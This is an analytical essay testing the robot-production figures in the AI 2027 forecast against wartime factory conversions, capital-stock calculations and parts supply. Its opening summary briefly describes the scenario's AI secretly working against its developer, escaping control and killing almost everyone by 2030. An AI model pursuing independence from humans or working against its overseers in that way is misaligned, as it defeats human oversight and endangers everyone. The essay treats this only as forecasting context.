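# Factory conversion and robot production in the AI 2027 scenario

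## What the scenario assumes about robots and factories

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it online on 3 April 2025. About a million people visited the site within weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, on its podcast. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who has done research on AI safety; and Romeo Dean, who was finishing a degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it readable.

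*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own AI research during 2027 while a Chinese rival stays a few months behind. In the autumn OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and by December 2027 has superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It loses control of the AI, which kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain retreats to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, rebuilds from there, and by April 2028 has a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials.

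Robots matter to the plot because a superintelligence in a data centre still depends on people to supply its power and chips. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that the important strategic change comes when the AIs no longer need humans. In AI 2027, they reach that point through a robot economy, a network of AI-run factories, mines and robots that makes more of itself. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls such self-sufficiency nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

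### The two ramps

The slowdown ending gives more explicit arithmetic than the race ending. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a company that bought and converted 10% of the car factories might be able to make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts doing this in February 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues then project a million robots a month by mid-2028, an annual rate of 12 million.

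The 100,000 figure assumes that one robot replaces one car. AI 2027 gives no similar derivation for the million, which is due in four or five months. That is ten times what the converted tenth of the American car industry would yield, or as many robots as the whole industry makes cars. The gap could be closed by converting more plants, by building several small robots in the time it takes to build one car, or by Chinese output, if the total includes it. AI 2027 does not specify which, and its later chapters never confirm that production hit the target. By October 2028, it reports only that exponential growth in robots and factories has continued.

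In the race ending, production ramps up more slowly. America and China both create special economic zones (SEZs), areas where the government waives ordinary regulation and AI acts as central planner. Some of the new capacity is used for consumer goods and weapons, but most is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
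|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | April 2028 | December 2027 |
| Robot build-up starts | February 2028 | During 2028, no month given |
| A million robots a month | Projected for mid-2028 | By the end of 2028 |
| Time from superintelligence | Two or three months | About a year |

The calendar dates depend on when superintelligence arrives, which is a separate forecast. The scenario's claim about robots is the lag in the bottom row, which differs between the two endings by a factor of four or more. Part of the difference arises because conversion in the slowdown ending oddly begins two months before superintelligence, under a model that beats top experts at "nearly every" cognitive task. Counting from the start of conversion in February makes the lag four or five months, still less than half the lag in the race ending.

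AI 2027 uses "robot" broadly. According to a footnote, the slowdown figure is a total across all the new kinds, listed as general-purpose humanoids (robots of roughly human shape), autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Another footnote adds that many of the robots cannot move and are really new machine tools, and the May 2028 chapter also counts drones and missiles. This makes the target a good deal easier to reach than it sounds, because a car factory has far less to change if it switches to self-driving cars than if it switches to humanoids, and small drones are simpler than either. It also means that humanoid sales alone cannot confirm or refute the figure of a million. A breakdown by type would help, but Kokotajlo and colleagues give none.

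In the race ending, the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to stand alone. Trade with the human economy shortens this, because a young robot economy can buy parts and materials and salvage what it needs from old equipment. AI 2027 predicts that this help will be very large early on and matter less as the robot economy outgrows the human economy. Elsewhere it says that growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. Today's economy doubles roughly every twenty years. Dividing that by 10^1.5, or about 32, gives a doubling time of seven or eight months, which is consistent with a one-year doubling time shortened by trade.

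In the scenario, robot production reaches a million a month much faster than it would by doubling yearly, because it uses existing plants, suppliers and workers. Once these are all in use, growth is limited by how fast robot factories can build more robot factories. Evidence about refitting old plants is therefore relevant to the first phase, and evidence about how fast machines can reproduce themselves is relevant to the second. Growth in the second phase has to accelerate sharply to match the scenario. Doubling once a year from a million a month at the end of 2028 would give a little over two million a month by early 2030, but by then the scenario's robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean.

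### From car plant to robot economy

Design takes little time in the scenario. The AIs still need real-world tests, but fewer than human engineers would, because they have excellent simulators and because firms such as Tesla have already built large fleets of robots, and the plants to make them, by 2027. Readers can check that last assumption. The bottleneck is buying, assembling and moving equipment.

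OpenBrain pays for its factories with shares. The company is worth $10 trillion by February 2028, so a fraction of a percent of its equity is enough to pay for the plants it wants; half a percent would be $50 billion. Factory owners expect huge profits and compete to become partners. The workers are human at first, displaced from other jobs and drawn by very high pay. The AI watches each of them by camera and explains which piece goes where, by phone or, in the race ending, through augmented-reality glasses. Other copies of the AI phone every current and potential supplier to track each part.

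All this would make managerial attention plentiful. Alexander gave Patel the example of SpaceX, where a rocket has some 10,000 parts in its supply chain. Elon Musk can personally chase only a few of them, but a superintelligence could assign a separate copy of itself to each one full-time. This is a reasonable account of how to cut waiting, mistakes and idle labour, but it does less to explain how to shorten the weeks or months it takes to build a large machine tool. For that, the scenario relies on the quality of the AI's designs and on having plenty of existing equipment to adapt.

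The first robots help build newer factories and laboratories, which make better robots. This cycle repeats until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own energy and raw materials. AI 2027 assumes that the robot economy will by then have stockpiled mining machines and solar panels to do this.

In the slowdown ending, both governments announce the zones in February 2028, and by May the zones are running, mostly as factories for robots and industrial machinery. Three months is very little time to build a factory on a new site, so the early zones are easiest to picture as converted plants with a new legal boundary around them. Alexander's view is similar. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, existing car factories in or around Detroit come first, with human staff in a normal city, and desert zones are the "next-stage solution". Small zones of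 a few city blocks might cover some of the first stage.

The same essay lists what the AIs must obtain: money, government support and factories. They supply the talent themselves. The list comes from Willow Run, the bomber plant Ford built in the Second World War, which had plenty of all four. Alexander thinks money is easy to get because nobody would turn down shares in a superintelligence. Factories look easy to get too, since OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American car companies except Tesla combined. Government support is the least certain of the three.

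### The research behind the figures

Five supplements accompany the scenario, and none is about robots. They cover timelines, compute, AI goals, security and "takeoff", the speed at which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence. Alexander credits them with turning a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. The AI Futures Project also thanks outside forecasters for independent estimates, which covered timelines, takeoff and revenue.

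The robot figures have only a short appendix, "Robot economy doubling times", which accompanies both endings. It compares the plan to wartime conversion and gives some reference points for how fast a robot economy might double, including a rough calculation of how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. It also refers readers to the research organisation Forethought for a treatment that its authors "basically agree with". For the number of robots and the dates, Alexander points to an article by Benjamin Todd, *How quickly could robots scale up?* The forecast of robot production therefore had much less work behind it than the AI forecasts that precede it, and its authors say in the appendix that they are very uncertain.

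In August 2026 the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* still had the robot passages of April 2025, with the same numbers. The one dated addition, from 22 November 2025, is a note that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in 2026, but Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a proposal and not a prediction, so it is not a new forecast of the ramp-up in robot production.

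### A year, or less, or more

Alexander gave Patel the fullest explanation of the conversion speed. The fastest conversion the team could find was the American car industry's move into bombers, which took about three years from the decision to a rate of one bomber an hour. He said a superintelligence that avoided the blunders and cut through the bureaucracy might do it three times faster, in about a year. The appendix uses a multiple of about five, which would shorten the same three years to about seven months. In the slowdown ending, production reaches a million robots a month four or five months after the first purchase, which implies a multiple of seven to nine.

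The appendix may use a different wartime baseline, but it does not specify one. Either way, the year is the fairest figure to hold the authors to, because it appears in the race ending and they defended it in conversation. The slowdown ending assumes something much more extreme.

Patel objected that bombers were much simpler than humanoid robots. Alexander replied that 1940s bomber factories were also much simpler than a modern car factory. His reply is fair, but a more sophisticated plant could also be harder to convert, because it may have more in it to refit.

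Kokotajlo and Alexander disagree about whether industry could be converted to robot production in a year. Kokotajlo is "relatively bullish" because several companies were already making humanoids in 2025, these would be cheaper and better by 2027, and existing car factories could be converted. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo in October 2025, wrote of a robot economy "in months". Alexander, who wrote much of the prose describing the ramp-up, is sceptical that anyone could convert industry that quickly, but concedes that his objection rests on "vague heuristics" and that his co-authors have researched the question. He also told Patel that there was only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as they do in the scenario, a figure that covers the whole story, including AI progress.

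Kokotajlo asked Patel when the robot economy could keep going without any humans alive, assuming an army of superintelligences in early 2028 and a president eager to deploy them. Patel guessed around 2040, though he hadn't worked through the numbers. Kokotajlo summarized their difference as ten years versus one. Self-sufficiency is a much later milestone than producing a million robots a month, so someone could accept that production rate and still agree with Patel.

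### Permission to build

All of these speeds assume that governments allow the build-up. Alberto Romero, writing in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), argues that AI 2027 gives this too little attention. Romero says that an AI able to do everything better than people is not necessarily doing it in the world, and that once intelligence is solved, the bottleneck moves elsewhere. Leaders may panic and shut the project down, or see an amusing demonstration and do nothing. Crowds may march against unemployment. Fifty-year-old workers do not drop old routines overnight, somebody has to process the paperwork, and it is unclear whether a data centre full of geniuses can make robots as quickly as it updates its software.

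Romero puts no number on the delay and grants that some of these frictions will turn out not to matter. AI 2027 includes such frictions elsewhere but assumes that factories are exempt from them. OpenBrain's net approval is around −20% in March 2028, voters mostly want AI to stop, and in the race ending new medicines still move through the drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace.

Their reason is competition with China. Alexander told Patel that Washington and Beijing will each believe that whoever brings superintelligence into the economy first gains a large lead, so both will waive the rules. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had raised similar bottlenecks. The blog essay argues that if full automation means growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation 25%, then a delay of more than a year or so is "slow-motion national suicide". A final argument is that, if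 all else fails, a superintelligence will be very good at lobbying.

This is a good argument that governments would want to say yes, but a weaker one about how soon they would. The growth figures can persuade a president only if the president believes them before the growth happens, and Romero's oblivious politician does not. Alexander accepts that the argument depends on an arms race. He tells Patel that without one, the geniuses are more likely to sit in their data centre until somebody lets them out. In the slowdown ending, the robots keep multiplying even after America and China reach a treaty in July 2028 and the arms build-up slows over the summer, presumably because by then the robots pay for themselves.

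The sequence is also a problem, because the exemption is strongest in empty desert, while the first robots come from car plants in towns, where people live next door and labour, planning and environmental law already apply. A government can suspend much of that law in an emergency. But in the slowdown ending, output rises to a million during those same months, so even a short legal fight would use up much of the schedule. The race ending allows a year, so there would be time for one.

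Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of the automation company Mechanize, questioned the zones' premise of a separate AI economy when Patel interviewed them soon after he interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander. They argued that working within existing supply chains and markets is far more efficient than setting up alone. Semiconductors, for example, draw on materials and suppliers from all over the world. Erdil doubted that a self-reinforcing industrial loop could be as small as one manufacturing city in a desert, though he thought it could be much smaller than the whole world.

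But Erdil and Besiroglu are less worried than Romero about getting permission to deploy. Erdil said people judge how hard deployment will be from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where looser rules would have been useful but would not have doubled the economy. Because broad automation is worth so much more, Erdil thinks the usual fears of regulatory and political limits are overstated. Besiroglu added that the many Americans who own homes and retirement accounts would do very well out of it. Both expect countries to differ, with growth fastest where the rules are loosest. The scenario requires only two countries to agree, but they must do so at once.

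Their objection is only a limited challenge to the figure of a million robots a month, because in the scenario the zones buy from the human economy throughout 2028, and AI 2027 assumes this trade speeds them up. It is a stronger challenge to the one-year doubling time, which is estimated for self-sufficient zones, and to the date at which the AIs could do without people. Patel suggested to Erdil that Kokotajlo might reply that the robot economy can keep ordering components from ordinary suppliers indefinitely, provided it grows fast enough to end up with more physical power than everyone else.

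## Evidence from wartime production and fast factory building

Alexander's one-year conversion estimate starts from Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which made B-24 Liberator bombers. Histories confirm that the plant took three years to reach a rate of one bomber an hour, but it was not a converted factory.

### Willow Run

The Army Air Corps sent Ford letters of intent for the B-24 on 21 February 1941, and Ford broke ground at Willow Run on 18 April, according to a scholarly *Chronology* of the plant. The first bomber came out on 10 September 1942. Output then grew slowly. Sherman, writing in a local newspaper, counts 56 bombers in 1942, 31 in January 1943 and 190 that June. Production peaked in March 1944, 37 months after the letters, at one bomber every 63 minutes of working time. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history, puts the peak in April and gives 453 bombers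 in 468 hours, from two nine-hour shifts six days a week. "A bomber an hour" therefore meant about 450 a month.

The first bomber came about 19 months into the 37. Better managers could plausibly have saved much of the remaining time, since by then Ford had the building and over half of its eventual workforce. But reaching full output in a year would also have required building and equipping the plant much faster.

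Design changes caused a lot of the trouble. Ford's assembly lines depended on a fixed design, and the government kept altering it. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, a study for an American defence think tank, reports that 372 changes to the initial B-24 design required 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling at Ford. Changes to the nose-turret gun in 1943 took another 208,000 hours of retooling. Ford responded by building in blocks, finishing a batch of the old design while it prepared the line for the next one. Critics called the plant "Will it Run", and in August 1943 the Army Air Forces confronted Ford about repeatedly missing schedules.

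The plant also lacked housing for its workers. The site was mostly farmland, and Michigan Tech describes very high turnover as people left for better jobs in Detroit. In May 1942 the National Housing Agency announced a "Bomber City" of 6,000 homes. In August the War Production Board cut the plan to 2,500, two days after state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant. The first public dormitories opened in February 1943, five months after the first bomber, and the first family apartments opened that August. This contradicts Alexander's statement to Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the housing went up at the same time as the factory, "and then everything went very quickly".

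Alexander calls the episode "a comedy of errors" that a superintelligence would avoid. That seems right about the housing, but the design changes are harder to blame on bad management, because many came from what crews learned in combat. The robots in AI 2027 also improve from one generation to the next, so the AIs would have to hold each design fixed for a while or make the production lines much easier to change.

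### New plants and converted ones

Willow Run was a greenfield factory, meaning it was built on a new site. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, bulldozers cleared a woodlot on Henry Ford's farm to make room for it. The Astral Codex Ten essay correctly says that the government asked Ford to build a bomber factory. When talking with Patel, though, Alexander used the bomber plants as his example of converted car factories, while allowing that some were new. The appendix to AI 2027 mentions only conversion.

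Large weapons were normally built in new plants. Wanek reports that by October 1941 carmakers planned to do 62% of their defence work in new government-funded plants and 38% in converted ones. William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who led Roosevelt's production effort, did not expect carmakers to turn their existing lines over to aircraft. He thought new factories would need a year to 18 months to reach quantity production, according to a Time report from the period.

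Some of this reluctance was commercial, as carmakers' sales were recovering. Estimates of how much car-making capacity could switch to war work ran from 15% to 50%, with the industry's own figures at the low end. A Senate committee noted that carmakers changed their minds about convertibility only after the government made car production impossible, which it did in early 1942. By July about 95% of the industry was on defence work. In AI 2027 the factory owners are eager to take part from the start, so the scenario reasonably leaves out this delay.

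General Motors converted an existing car plant at Linden, New Jersey, to build fighter aircraft. The plant had made Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Pontiacs since 1937. On 21 January 1942 the company put it into a new aircraft division with four other East Coast plants, according to *From Building Buicks to Bombers During WWII*. That spring General Motors began stripping out the car machinery. It raised the roof by 26 feet to fit overhead cranes and added a runway and hangar, according to General Aviation News (2020). The division got its contract for 1,800 Wildcat fighters on 18 April, and the first one flew on 31 August. History of War's *Eastern Aircraft Division FM-1 Wildcat* puts output in 1943 at just over 800.

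Linden produced its first aircraft about seven months after the new division was formed, compared with 19 months at Willow Run, helped by a design that another company, Grumman, was already building. But 800 a year is only about 70 a month. AI 2027's claim is about production in large numbers, and Linden's conversion delivered only a quick start.

Machine tools were a major reason wartime production took so long to ramp up. Wanek gives delivery times of six to 12 months. Ford had to design 8,128 new tools just to make aircraft engines, and in late 1943 Chrysler's engine plant in Chicago still had only three-quarters of the roughly 7,000 it needed. Other firms hoarded tools, sometimes without using them. An AI that tracked every machine in the country could fix the hoarding, but factories would still have to wait for new tools.

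### How much a demand shock speeds things up

Willow Run and Linden are single plants. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, looks at whole industries before and after a demand shock, which is a sudden large rise in demand such as one caused by a war. It expresses growth as a yearly multiple, so 2.8 means output becomes 2.8 times as large each year. The last column below divides growth after the shock by growth before it.

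| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

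Denain and Rivière's headline range of 1.4 to 2.2 fits fighters, tanks and shells, but not drones or rubber, an industry that started from near zero and took four years to build. The drone figure is odd because, according to the same report, production grew from artisan workshops to more than two million drones a year.

Denain and Rivière apply the range to robots by multiplying current yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying gives growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to seven months (they publish five to eight). For robot arms, wheeled robots and drones, which are more mature products, they get a doubling every 10 to 16 months. Even at the fastest of these rates, output would grow only about fivefold in a year, so reaching a million robots a month one year after superintelligence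 would require making about 200,000 a month when it arrived.

However, average yearly growth hides how much growth varied from year to year. Wanek's totals for American tanks are 331 in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. The average multiple is the same 4.47 as in the table, but the yearly increases were twelvefold, sixfold and 1.2-fold. Growth slowed in 1943 largely because the Army wanted fewer tanks. The plants could have made 7,705 a month, but production peaked at about 4,000. The early increases are probably a better guide for products that start from very little, as humanoids do, and they are much more favourable to AI 2027 than the average.

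Denain and Rivière are unsure whether their cases are too pessimistic for robots, because a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than anything in the table, or too optimistic, because wartime governments could redirect whole industries by order. AI 2027 assumes both robots this valuable and government backing, so it should fall near the top of the range or above it, even before any allowance for superintelligence. Denain and Rivière make no such allowance, since they assume human engineers and managers throughout and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

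### Building and refitting factories today

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière expect that a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. Most Western countries need two years or more. Refitting an existing plant is faster there, and a full retool of an American car plant takes six to 10 months. As an example, Denain and Rivière give eight to 10 months for switching Ford's 3-million-square-foot factory in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles.

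Refits at this pace would use up most of the scenario's schedule. If work began on the day superintelligence arrived, the first robots would appear six to 10 months later. That would leave two to six months to reach full output in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, the target date would pass before the first line started. These times also favor the scenario, because Louisville switched from one kind of vehicle to another, and trial production is far below full output. A new plant in the American desert would produce nothing in 2028 unless the AIs could build it several times faster than anyone does now.

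### The argument for a faster ramp

Kokotajlo explained his reasoning in January 2025, three months before AI 2027 appeared, in a comment on Todd's article about scaling up robots. He called the numbers "wild guesses". If people ran the build-up and treated humanoids as the key to winning a war, he expected output to grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion a year five years later. He based this on combat aircraft production, which by his quick reading of the data grew tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. But two years of tenfold growth followed by three of doubling would turn 10,000 into 8 million, not a billion. Todd replied that wartime industry had not quite managed tenfold growth for five years running.

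Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence might need only a week to study data from firms such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Ford and plan the refit of existing factories. The refit would then take six months and bring output to a million robots a year. The fastest refits now take about that long, so this timing is not outlandish, though the AIs would have to refit many plants at once. He then guessed that output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence, which would require a thousandfold rise in the remaining six months. AI 2027 is far more cautious. Its figure of a million new robots a month is about one eightieth of that rate and covers every kind of robot.

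The case for such speed draws heavily on Elon Musk's companies. Kokotajlo thought SpaceX moved about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. He concluded that physical bottlenecks cannot be as tight as sceptics suppose, and that a superintelligence should be at least as far above Musk as Musk is above typical competitors. Alexander similarly compared SpaceX with NASA. Patel answered that SpaceX had still needed two decades of experiments, many of which failed in unexpected ways. Robots may need less experimentation than rockets, and Patel allowed that they might be mostly a software problem by now. SpaceX is decent evidence that management can change the pace by a large multiple, but much weaker evidence of how large, because comparing an outstanding firm with a slow one favours a high estimate and firms differ in more than their managers.

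AI 2027's footnote on conversion speed also cites Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for the claim that Musk built xAI's Colossus, one of the world's largest data centres, in about 10% of the normal time. Kokotajlo and colleagues take this "with a massive grain of salt" and add that they would otherwise project much faster growth. They are right to discount it. The news story they link to is about a figure of 19 days. If that were a tenth of the normal time, the normal time would be about six months, which is very short for planning and building a site of that size. The 19 days probably covered only a late stage of the work. Huang was also praising a customer. Moreover, a data centre takes in finished equipment, whereas a robot factory has to get new machinery making parts accurately and at speed.

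Patel objected that bombers were simpler than humanoids, and Alexander replied that bomber factories were simpler too. Both points concern absolute complexity, but for a refit, the difference between the old product and the new one matters more. That difference was large in the 1940s, when a car had around 5,000 parts and a B-25 bomber about 165,000. Someone replying to Kokotajlo's comment suspected that the gap between a car plant and a modern robot plant is even wider. Kokotajlo answered that cars and humanoids share batteries, motors, electronics and sensors, and that their tolerances seem similar. Humanoids also don't need the giant casting press that Tesla uses for car bodies. Kokotajlo probably has the stronger argument about final assembly, but the joints are less familiar, since a humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong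 movement.

People managed all of these historical projects, so none can show what superintelligent managers would do. The histories also don't separate the time lost to bad decisions, mistakes and missing parts from the time the physical work needed, and the size of the speed-up depends on that split. If half of a project's time goes to physical work that nobody can hurry, perfect management can at most double its speed. A threefold speed-up requires that share to be no more than a third, and a fivefold speed-up no more than a fifth, unless the AIs also find faster ways to do the physical work.

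A third of Willow Run's 37 months would be about 12 months. Chrysler's tank arsenal in Detroit, also a new plant, took seven months to build in 1940 and 1941, and machine tools took six to 12 months to arrive. Construction and tool delivery could both fit into 12 months if they overlapped completely, but that would leave at most five months to go from the first bomber to full output, which took Ford 18 months.

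## Calculations from factory output, capital and components

Several authors have started from measurable quantities, such as the weight of a car plant or the world's output of gearboxes, because wartime factories can't show how fast superintelligent managers would work. Some of their calculations estimate how quickly a robot economy could double, which matters most after production has reached a million robots a month. Others estimate how many robots existing industry could make, which tests the million-a-month figure more directly.

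### A factory's weight in cars

The appendix to AI 2027 estimates how long a modern car factory takes to make its own weight in cars. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess the weight of Tesla's Shanghai plant by scaling up from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor, or about 0.13 tons per square foot. At the same density, the Shanghai plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 0.6 million tons. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would take 0.4 years, or about five months, to make its own weight in cars.

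Kokotajlo and colleagues claim only that the factory takes less than a year, which leaves room for error about the building. They also note that a skyscraper needs a heavier frame than a low factory. The more serious problem is that a car plant mostly assembles things, and nearly all of those 1.5 million tons arrive as steel, battery cells and finished parts. An economy that reproduces itself must also double its steel mills, parts makers, mines and power stations, so the calculation should include their weight. If they weighed four times as much as the car plant, the estimate would rise from five months to two years. For a doubling time of one year, they could weigh only about one and a half times as much as the car plant.

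American figures give some idea of how much of production happens outside the factory. NIST (2024), the US national standards agency, estimates that manufacturers added $2.4 trillion of value in 2022, and that outside industries such as mining, power and trucking added almost $2 trillion more to the same goods. The outside share for a single car plant would be much higher, because the plant also buys from other manufacturers.

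Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the robot economy to depend on human mines at first. They argue that by the time it outgrew those mines, millions of superintelligences would have found new deposits and new ways to exploit them, such as robots that strip-mine the seabed and chemical processes that get more out of raw ore. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that materials would run out, but the robot economy would also have to build the new mines and refineries, which lengthens its doubling time.

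The appendix also suggests that doubling could take far less than a year, because plants and insects often double within weeks. Its most extreme example is an engineered alga that doubles twice a day. Living things prove that matter can copy itself this fast, but they provide little evidence about converted car plants in 2028.

### Forethought's doubling times

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note published seven weeks after AI 2027, makes its calculations in dollars. It assumes that cheap and plentiful AI runs today's machines.

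One estimate of the doubling time divides the value of American manufacturing's capital by the value manufacturing adds in a year. If a billion-dollar factory adds a billion dollars of value a year, all in the form of new factories, the stock of factories doubles in a year. Forethought's 2022 figures are $5.4bn of capital and $2.6bn of value added, which gives a doubling time of about two years.

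Both figures should be in trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series puts manufacturing at $2.67 trillion in 2022, and a NIST chart shows the sector's capital on a scale that runs to $6 trillion. A stock of $5.4 trillion would be a plausible share, about a sixth, of the $33.7 trillion that the bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* gives for all private nonresidential capital. This error does not change the ratio. Forethought's summary table also inverts the ratio, but the worked example has it correct.

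Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. It could be longer, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation omits the cost of human labour, but automated plants could shorten it by running day and night. The largest adjustment is for better management, which Forethought thinks might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The adjusted estimate is "roughly 1 year or less".

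According to NIST, a third of manufacturing's capital is intellectual property, such as designs and software, which AIs could copy or replace without building anything. Leaving it out would cut the starting figure from two years to about 16 months. On the other hand, the value added includes food, fuel and medicines. A cannery can't make machine tools, so much of the sector would need converting before all its output could become new factories. The $5.4 trillion also excludes the mines and power stations that supply manufacturing.

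Forethought also estimates how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours, and under AI direction it might be twice as productive as the average worker, so its labour would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought puts the cost of today's humanoids at $30,000 to $150,000, so the same calculation gives a payback time of between six weeks and seven and a half months.

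Forethought considers five months too short, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. If the robot population doubled every year, a company that normally spreads this cost over ten years would have to recover all of it in one. Hurried construction also costs more, and doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Both effects fade when the doubling time is around two years, so Forethought raises its estimate to one to two years. It then halves this, assuming that half the cost of making a robot today pays for human thinking, and again arrives at about a year or less.

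Both methods therefore support the one-year doubling time in the race ending only after guessed adjustments of a factor of two or more. The second method also values robot labour at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same work. Forethought gives the second method less weight than the first and describes the whole note as rough. The note's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

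A year is only the initial doubling time, since robots should get cheaper to make with experience. Forethought expects their number to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. The scenario's events of 2030 require the fast end of that range, because the robot economy fills the zones and large parts of the ocean little more than a year after reaching a million robots a month. Suppose trade with the human economy shortens the first doubling to seven months. If each doubling then took half as long as the last, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 14 months, so only materials and energy would limit growth. If growth sped up only after every third doubling, Forethought's figure for the economy as a whole, output would only quadruple in those 14 months.

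### How many robots replace a car

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which Alexander cites for the number of robots, also bases its estimate on weight. The world produces about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 million tons, which is the weight of 1.7 billion robots of 80 kg. Todd assumes that conversion is 50% efficient and rounds the result to a billion robots a year, "perhaps in under 5 years". Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make a build-up two to ten times faster than history suggests.

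This works out at about nine robots per car, whereas AI 2027 assumes one. At Todd's ratio, converting a tenth of the American car industry would yield over 900,000 robots a month instead of 100,000. That would be close to the million projected for mid-2028.

Readers questioned the comparison by weight. One pointed out that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car. Todd accepted that this could make robots twice as hard to build, but thought that lighter and non-humanoid robots might offset the difference, and that the estimate was rough enough to hold even if they didn't. Todd also relayed a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production, and agreed that someone should check such inputs. At that rate, AI 2027's 12 million a year would need only about an eighth of current production, so lithium is a much bigger problem for Todd's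 figure than for the scenario's.

Another reader raised maintenance, since a broken motor or sensor might mean flying in technicians. Todd replied that robots with a three-year life shouldn't need much maintenance, and that repair shops would become as common as garages. One response was that a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles, and its upkeep might cost more than twice its price. Todd's article allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance. Upkeep has little effect on how many robots a factory can make, but it weakens Forethought's estimate of a five-month payback, which assumes work around the clock and excludes repair costs.

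Output per square foot suggests that a converted car factory could make about one robot for each car it used to make. Denain and Rivière base their estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the humanoid maker Agility aims to produce 10,000 robots a year. They treat 60% of that target as realistic, which gives about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 cars per square foot in car factories.

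At that density, a million humanoids a month would need about 130 million square feet, equal to about 24 new plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. That is slightly more than the American car industry would need to build its million cars a month. Staffing the plants would be easier. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

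The density is itself a forecast, because RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year. AI-designed production lines might do much better, and small robots take up less room. Floor space is probably a better guide than weight to how much assembly a plant can do, since a robot with many joints needs far more assembly work per kilogram than a car body. AI 2027's one-for-one assumption is the safer of the two, but it does not close the tenfold gap between the converted plants' output and the million robots.

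### Parts

A commenter on Todd's article argued that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because car plants depend on the many suppliers around them and stop when a part fails to arrive. The commenter thought complex humanoids were more like surgical robots than cars, since surgical robots are also expensive and full of precision joints, and expected humanoids to take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production.

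Denain and Rivière test this objection part by part for a much simpler humanoid. They divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot, assuming that all of the output goes to humanoids. The first column of figures below is theirs, and the second shows how much output would have to grow to make 12 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's output | Growth needed for 12 million |
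|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (thighs) | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers (elbows) | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers (wrists, fingers) | 1,000,000 | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | about 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.6-fold |

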